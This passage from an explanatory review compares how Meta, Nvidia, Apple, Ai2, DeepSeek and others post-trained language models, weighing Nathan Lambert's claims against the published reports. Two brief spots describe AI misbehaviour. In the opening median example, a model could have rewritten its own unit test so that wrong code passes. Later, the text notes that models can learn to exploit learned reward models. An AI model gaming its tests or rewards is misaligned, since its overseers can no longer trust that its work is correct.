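3. A parser and a linter, programs that inspect code without running it, look for syntax errors, uninitialized variables and similar faults.
4. The model writes unit tests, which are small programs that compare the solution's output with the expected output. Meta runs them in an isolated environment.
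5. If anything fails, the model gets the problem, its faulty solution and the error messages, and tries again.
6. Meta keeps only the conversations that end with code that passes every check.

About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and then corrected by the model.

Suppose the model has to write a program that finds the median of a list, and its program sorts the numbers and returns the one just past the middle. For 1, 2, 3 and 4, it returns 3. A unit test expects 2.5, so the program fails, and the model rewrites it to average the two middle numbers. But the process also allowed the model to change its tests, so it could have edited this one to expect 3, and the wrong program would have passed. Meta acknowledged that its checks only approximate correctness.

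About 1.2 million more examples covered skills that Meta couldn't easily check by running code, such as explaining or documenting it. The model wrote an explanation of existing code, then tried to recreate the code from the explanation alone. Llama 3 scored the result against the original, and Meta kept the highest-scoring examples. Meta also had the model translate programs from common languages into less common ones, such as Python into PHP, and checked the translations by compiling and running them.

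Ordinary coding answers often mix prose with code fragments that won't run, so Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to grade them for correctness and style. When Meta kept only answers with full marks, benchmark results got worse because the filter had removed too many hard prompts. Meta then revised the answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed.

### How much still came from people

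In his August post, Lambert wrote that "the only human data aspect is the preference data". For the answers to everyday requests, this is close. Scialom said Llama 3's post-training had "basically, almost" no human-written answers. As a description of the whole process, though, it is too strong:

- People wrote the prompts for rejection sampling, and Meta asked them for math problems in areas where the model was weak.
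- Annotators edited answers as well as ranking them.
- Linguists and native speakers supplied 2.4% of the SFT data for languages other than English.
- For tool use, such as searching the web, annotators ranked or corrected individual messages. Meta skipped rejection sampling there because it brought no gains.
- Safety data came mainly from people, and annotation teams wrote answers to safety prompts according to Meta's guidelines.

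The first two items partly support Lambert, because the prompts and edits came from the same work as the preferences. Safety is the clearest exception.

The mix of topics shows where people's judgments went. These are shares of Meta's preference data and of its SFT data for helpfulness, which excludes safety:

| Topic | Human comparisons | SFT examples |
|---|---|---|
| General English | 82.0% | 52.7% |
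| Code | 6.9% | 14.9% |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.9% | 21.2% |
| Other languages | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Exam-like questions | – | 8.1% |
| Long documents | – | 0.1% |

Code, reasoning and tools made up 36% of the SFT examples but only 13% of the comparisons. In these areas, Meta could often check synthetic answers by running code or comparing them with a known result. Meta also relied mostly on synthetic examples for long documents, because having people read such long texts and write examples would have been too tedious and slow.

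Lambert also recognized that post-training still required much human labor. On the day of the Llama 3.1 release, he noted in Interconnects' *Llama 3.1 405B, Meta’s AI strategy, and the new, open frontier model* that Scale AI, a data-labeling company, claimed credit as a post-training partner. In August he estimated, from Llama 2's numbers and rumors, that Meta had spent $10 million to $20 million or more on preference data. He is more careful in his later course slides than in the August sentence, writing that synthetic data has "largely won" for SFT, but that the picture for preference data is mixed and people still do much of the curation.

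### Model collapse

Lambert also claimed in August that model collapse, the decay of models that train on the output of earlier models, is "overblown". Shumailov and colleagues had warned of it in Nature in 2024. Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think* explains that a model's output tends to miss rare cases, so the next model sees fewer of them, and the errors build up over generations. Lambert argued that this happens only in a contrived setting, where developers throw away the original data after generating new data.

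Theory supports much of this. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) shows that, in a series of linear models, the error grows without limit if each generation's synthetic data replaces the previous data, but stays below a fixed bound if it is added to that data. The bound holds even as the real data's share shrinks, for example to a tenth of the total after nine synthetic batches of the same size. Generating more synthetic data per generation while still discarding the real data only slows the growth in error. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) likewise proves that collapse is unavoidable under pure replacement for Gaussian (bell-curve) data, and finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome.

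Whether Lambert's "only" holds, however, depends on the definition of "model collapse." *Position* (2025) points out that researchers use the term in several ways. Some mean error that grows without limit, which accumulating data prevents. Others count any serious harm to later models as collapse, and argue that it persists unless synthetic data's share of the total shrinks toward zero.

Meta's 8B and 70B models improved significantly when they were trained on code data from a larger model. The 405B model had no larger Llama to learn from, and in early experiments, training it on its own generated data did not help and could even make it worse. Meta introduced the execution feedback described above to solve this problem. It reports no scores for these experiments.

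This isn't model collapse in Shumailov's sense, since Meta did not describe a decline over many generations. It doesn't refute Lambert, but it shows a limit of his argument, because keeping the original data may prevent decay without improving the model. To improve, the 405B model needed information that its own answers lacked, such as whether a program ran. In math, Meta similarly discarded solutions that reached the wrong answer, and rejection sampling added human preferences through the reward model.

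Lambert still calls model collapse "an outdated worry" in his course slides. He gives more of the conditions in a chapter of his book, where he argues that training stays healthy with diverse teacher models, removal of duplicates, quality filters and some human data, according to the publisher's overview (Manning, *Synthetic Data*). Meta's recipe had versions of all four, although most of its teachers were other Llama models.

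## What Lambert concluded about frontier labs, and how it has held up

By August 2024 Lambert had three companies' reports to compare: Meta's on Llama 3.1, Nvidia's on Nemotron-4 340B, and Apple's on the models behind Apple Intelligence, the AI features in its phones and computers. He concluded in Interconnects that a "new default recipe" had replaced the one from InstructGPT, and that it required four assumptions:

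1. Synthetic data can be better than human data, especially for example answers to hard tasks.
2. RLHF can scale much further than SFT.
3. The best model takes several rounds of training and generation.
4. Data filtering is the most important part of training.

### The evidence from Nvidia and Apple

Nvidia is the clearest case for synthetic data. According to its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), models generated over 98% of the data for SFT and preference training. People annotated only about 20,000 examples, half for SFT and half for the reward model and preference training. Nvidia first trained an early version of its model on answers from Mixtral 8x7B, a smaller open model. That version outperformed Mixtral and generated the next batch of data. Real users' prompts still seemed harder than synthetic ones, since Mixtral's answers to them got lower helpfulness scores on average.

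Apple relied more on people. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024) reports that synthetic answers matched or beat human ones "for some specific domains", but that Apple still collected human-written answers for SFT. Lambert's remark that preferences were the only human data left is therefore wrong for Apple too.

For the second assumption, Lambert quoted Thomas Scialom, who had told Latent Space that RLHF was "so much more scalable" than SFT, as well as cheaper and easier. Scialom said he would spend "100%" of his alignment data budget on preferences. Meta had explained in the Llama 2 report that a model trained to imitate written answers also learns from the bad ones, and that its performance is limited by how well the best annotators write, a limit that preference data avoids. Lambert noted in Interconnects that the Llama 2 report was the first paper to present RLHF as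 a way to raise a model's best possible performance, while other groups had treated it more as a tool for style or safety.

Nvidia published scores after each stage, which makes it possible to see what preference training added:

| Stage | MT-Bench (conversation) | IFEval (instructions) | GSM8K (math) | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on code | 6.79 | 46.4 | 77.6 | 70.7 |
| General SFT | 7.99 | 61.4 | 87.9 | 66.5 |
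| DPO | 7.90 | 61.7 | 88.5 | 67.1 |
| RPO, first pass | 8.21 | 78.2 | 91.1 | 70.7 |
| RPO, second pass | 8.31 | 79.9 | 91.8 | 68.3 |
| RPO, third pass | 8.22 | 79.9 | 92.3 | 73.2 |

RPO, or reward-aware preference optimization, is Nvidia's variant of DPO. The first pass of RPO raised the IFEval score by 16.5 points, far more than DPO had. The next two passes together added only 1.7 points, and the final MT-Bench score was the same as after the first pass. The table supports preference training after SFT, but it also shows that the gains shrink quickly when the training is repeated.

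DPO keeps pushing two answers apart even when the rejected one is nearly as good. RPO addresses this by setting a target for the gap, equal to the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers. If that difference is 1 and the gap inside DPO's sigmoid is also 1, the RPO loss is zero and the DPO loss is 0.31. If training widens the gap to 5, the DPO loss drops to 0.01 while the RPO loss rises to 0.77, which pushes the gap back toward 1. Lambert's description of RPO as "reward model weighted DPO" is slightly off, because the scores set each pair's target, not its weight.

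Lambert counted two SFT rounds and four alignment rounds for Nvidia, compared with six rounds for Llama 3.1 and five for Llama 2, but Nvidia's rounds were different from Meta's. Nvidia's two SFT rounds were one stage on code and another on everything else, and it describes a single set of 300,000 preference pairs for all three RPO passes. Meta collected new human comparisons between rounds. Apple did too, using answers from a "committee" of its latest models, which it had trained with different methods.

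The companies also all stressed data quality. Apple tuned its SFT mixture by raising or lowering the share of each component, training a model and checking benchmarks. It added that quantity also mattered for small models, which improved greatly with more prompts, and it trained its phone-sized model on over a million answers from the committee. None of the companies compared the effect of filtering with that of the other parts of its recipe, so calling filtering "most important" is Lambert's judgment.

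### How far three reports can reach

Lambert relied on hearsay for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which published much less. He had heard that OpenAI was training its next models on 50 trillion tokens of largely synthetic data, and that Anthropic also had a huge synthetic corpus. He had also heard that the daily work of OpenAI's post-training team was to pick a domain, get the data and watch the model improve. For Google, he pointed to Gemini Flash, a small model that learned from a larger one.

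Lambert's inference about when the labs discovered synthetic data is especially weak. He dated the discovery to when they banned customers from training on their models' outputs, but a company might impose that ban just to stop rivals from copying its model.

The agreement among Meta, Nvidia and Apple is also less impressive than three independent discoveries would be, because some of it came from reading the same papers. Nvidia and Apple both cite Llama 2, and Apple tested its reward model's loss against Llama 2's margin and preferred its own.

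### Money and people

On the day of Llama 2's release, Lambert estimated Meta's spending on preference data at $25 million in one place and $20 million in another, assuming market prices. He soon cut this to about $8 million, saying in an Interconnects follow-up that he had confused prompts with conversation turns. The correction is rough, since he called the error a factor of 2, but going from $20 million to $8 million is a factor of 2.5, and he gave four turns per prompt as the reason. The $8 million estimate works out to about $5.60 for each of Meta's 1.4 million comparisons. He estimated the cost of the whole project at $20 million to $45 million.

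His later estimate of $10 million to $20 million or more for Llama 3.1 covered only the final model. None of these figures came from Meta, and they are useful only as orders of magnitude. At $5.60 each, Nvidia's 20,000 human examples would have cost about $110,000, or little over $1 million at ten times that price. Lambert responded that people did not regard Nemotron as a comparably strong fine-tune.

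In 2023, Lambert thought that one to three people could make a good SFT model but that RLHF like Meta's needed at least six to ten, partly because someone has to manage the data vendors. He expected the minimum to fall. In November 2024, he wrote in *Tülu 3*, the post launching Ai2's model of that name, that Meta's post-training team had about 200 people. That figure is the size of one rich company's team, not the minimum needed, but costs kept rising by other measures too. In *Q&A 3*, a mid-2026 session of his course, he advised viewers to assume that any meaningful training effort costs at least millions of dollars.

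Much of the money now goes to computing. In a November 2026 talk, Lambert showed estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing. Post-training's share rose from 5% in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining's fell from 67% to 7%. One reason is that models now train on long tasks. In a Microsoft training run, the median software engineering attempt took 93 minutes, compared with two minutes for an instruction-following attempt.

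Open projects also lack data for reinforcement learning. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, an account of training the open Marin models, says that very little high-quality data of this kind is public and that other new labs buy it privately. Lambert was right that frontier post-training would be expensive, but human preference data turned out not to be the main expense.

### Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1

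Ai2 set out to beat Meta's post-training with a simpler process. Tülu 3 starts from the Llama 3.1 base models and goes through SFT, DPO and RLVR. In RLVR, a program replaces the reward model and gives a reward only when the answer is correct. At first, Ai2 used it only for math and for instructions that a program can check.

Ai2's technical report gives these averages over twelve benchmarks:

| Model | 8B | 70B |
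|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 60.4 | 72.6 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 64.4 | 75.9 |
| Tülu 3 after RLVR | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct | 62.2 | 73.4 |

Lambert's claim to have surpassed Meta is correct on these averages, but it depends on the choice of tests. At 8B, nearly the whole lead comes from three of the twelve: safety, obscure facts, and a chat benchmark with an AI judge. On the other nine, Tülu 3 averages 69.8 and Llama 69.6. Ai2 also used GPT-4o to judge its preference pairs, help that Meta's team did not use. The result shows that a small team could catch up without six rounds of human comparisons, but it doesn't show that the team could have led.

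RLVR added little to the average, though it raised the 8B model's GSM8K score from 84.3 to 87.6. Two months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its recipe around this kind of training. For an experimental model, R1-Zero, it skipped SFT and applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, rewarding correct answers and the right format. The model went from solving 15.6% of problems on the first try in AIME 2024, a difficult math competition, to solving 71.0%. The full model, R1, went through a small SFT stage, reinforcement learning on reasoning, a second round of SFT on selected answers, and more reinforcement learning at the end.

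DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose two of eight answers to a math problem are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct answers are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. GRPO then divides these differences by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are correct, or all are wrong, none differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

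Lambert was right in his second assumption that reinforcement learning would scale much further than SFT, but what scaled furthest was training that rewarded answers that could be checked, not training on human feedback. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models when training R1 to reason because the model could learn to exploit them during a long training run. It brought them back at the end for general helpfulness and safety. Lambert recognized the shift quickly, and in February 2025 he described the new style of training in Interconnects as a "far bigger deal" than the emergence of RLHF.

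Meta also changed course with Llama 4, announced in April 2025, which used light SFT, then online reinforcement learning (on answers the model generates during training), then light DPO. Meta said that SFT and DPO could constrain a model too much and limit its exploration during reinforcement learning. It therefore used Llama models to tag easy SFT examples and removed more than half of the data, or 95% for Behemoth, the largest model. This supports Lambert's emphasis on filtering, although Meta was now selecting hard questions, whereas for Llama 3 it had mainly selected good answers.

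### Did the algorithm matter?

In August 2024 Lambert advised readers not to fixate on which algorithm a company used. He thought the teams mostly chose for simplicity, and that DPO was easier to scale but PPO and similar online methods could ultimately perform better. Meta, however, had just reported that DPO both required less compute and performed better for Llama 3.

Ai2 had run a more open comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, from June 2024. Ivison and colleagues trained models with DPO and PPO on the same preference data and found that PPO did better by up to 2.5% in math and 1.2% in general areas. Better preference data produced larger gains, up to 8% in instruction following and truthfulness. These results support both of Lambert's claims at the scale Ai2 tested, since PPO did better and data mattered more than the algorithm. Meta's result doesn't settle which method has the higher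 ceiling, because a method with a higher ceiling can still lose when a team has limited time and computing to get it working.

Apple's experience suggests that the choice of method does matter. Apple found that methods that learn from bad answers as well as good ones, including DPO and online reinforcement learning, were better for math and other reasoning, while rejection sampling was better for writing and following instructions. Apple's own online algorithm compares each answer's score with the average of the others. The four wine stain answers scored 1.9, 1.1, 0.4 and −0.7. The blotting answer (1.9) is 1.63 above the average of the other three, and the dryer answer (−0.7) is 1.83 below the average of the other three. Apple found this algorithm more effective than PPO, and it needs no value network.

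In a mid-2026 Interconnects conversation, Finbarr Timbers, a former colleague from Ai2, told Lambert that DPO began to disappear from leading recipes after R1. Lambert hypothesized that DPO had mostly corrected flaws left by SFT. In his view, a team that trains on answers from other companies' models teaches its model to write in ways that are unnatural for it, and DPO corrects the resulting flaws. A lab that generates its SFT data with its own models has fewer flaws to correct. He still thinks DPO is useful for a team starting out. Timbers suspected that fashion had contributed to DPO's decline, since no one had published a thorough comparison.

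By then Lambert's view that online methods could ultimately achieve better results looked right. His advice not to worry about the choice of method has held up less well, because large-scale reinforcement learning changed what models could do.

### Does a better reward model make a better chat model?

Meta had called reward-model accuracy "one of the most important proxies" for Llama 2-Chat's final quality. Lambert immediately agreed, and complained that no one was releasing a strong reward model for outsiders to study. He later helped build RewardBench, a public test of how often reward models prefer the better answer. In June 2024, Nvidia's reward model ranked first on it with 92.0%, compared with 84.7% for GPT-4o. On the benchmark's hardest chat comparisons, Nvidia's reward model scored 87%, while the language models Nvidia had tried as judges averaged 54%. Nvidia therefore switched to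 the reward model for ranking its synthetic pairs.

Whether a more accurate reward model also improves the trained model depends on how developers use its scores. Ivison and colleagues found that larger, better reward models improved math performance by up to 5% in PPO training but made little difference in other areas. Malik and colleagues, including Lambert, tested the link in *RewardBench 2* (2025). Scores on this harder benchmark predicted results well for best-of-N sampling, where the reward model only picks from finished answers, but less well for PPO. With PPO, weak reward models led to weak results, but beyond a certain point more accuracy did not reliably help. Reward models also did worse when they came from a different base model than the chat model.

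So Meta's statement holds better for Llama 2's rejection sampling, which also picks from finished answers, than for its PPO stage. This conclusion fits Lambert's argument about objective mismatch better than his first reaction to the Llama 2 report.

### Many specialists, one model

By June 2026 Lambert and Timbers saw another recipe spreading, which Xiaomi had introduced with its MiMo-V2-Flash model. They call it multi-teacher on-policy distillation:

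1. The lab trains a specialist for each area, such as math, code or web search, using SFT and then reinforcement learning.
2. The general model writes its own answers to prompts from all these areas.
3. For every token of an answer, the lab compares the general model's probabilities with the relevant specialist's and trains the general model to match them.

Step 3 measures the reverse KL divergence. Suppose the next word in an answer about the wine stain must be "cold" or "hot". The general model gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and the specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.4 · log(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 · log(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75, and it would be zero if the two models gave the same probabilities. This method gives feedback on each word, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives one reward for the whole answer. In *On-Policy Distillation*, an introduction from the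 company Thinking Machines, Lu (2025) attributes large savings in computing to this denser feedback.

Lambert and Timbers give two practical reasons for the change. Training on math, code and long tasks in one run eventually makes some skills worse as others improve, and separate teams can build specialists in parallel. But with Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia found that it couldn't simply merge teachers from very different training pipelines, probably because they had learned to reason in different ways. Nvidia distilled in two rounds with more than ten teachers, and the final model still scored somewhat below its specialists on most benchmarks.

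Other labs use simpler recipes. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft combined three specialist models through SFT on their answers, then ran more reinforcement learning. Timbers said it was unclear how much better on-policy distillation was than this approach.

The third of the four assumptions still holds in a new form, as labs now repeat cycles of reinforcement learning and distillation instead of collecting human comparisons for each round. The first is now common practice. Lambert told Timbers that labs use few human-written answers for SFT and that reward models are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. He thinks labs probably still use some human preference data, with synthetic preferences playing a bigger role, but he called this a guess.

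Timbers offered a counterexample to the decline of RLHF. For Nemotron 3 Super, Nvidia ran three rounds of RLVR, then reinforcement learning on software engineering, and finally a traditional RLHF stage. Timbers said this last stage brought "pretty massive gains" but gave no figures. If he is right, training on human preferences still improves models in ways that training on checked answers does not, and other labs may have dropped RLHF without testing what they lost.

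The evidence for all this comes from different companies than in 2024. The 2026 recipes in the review are from Xiaomi, DeepSeek, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese labs behind Kimi and GLM. None is from Meta, which had introduced Llama 4 with a blog post instead of a long report. Apple published a second report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), and Nvidia was still publishing in October 2026 with *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Lambert still offers little about the closed labs that outsiders can check. His November 2026 slides list OpenAI's latest GPT models among those trained with multi-teacher distillation, without citing a source.
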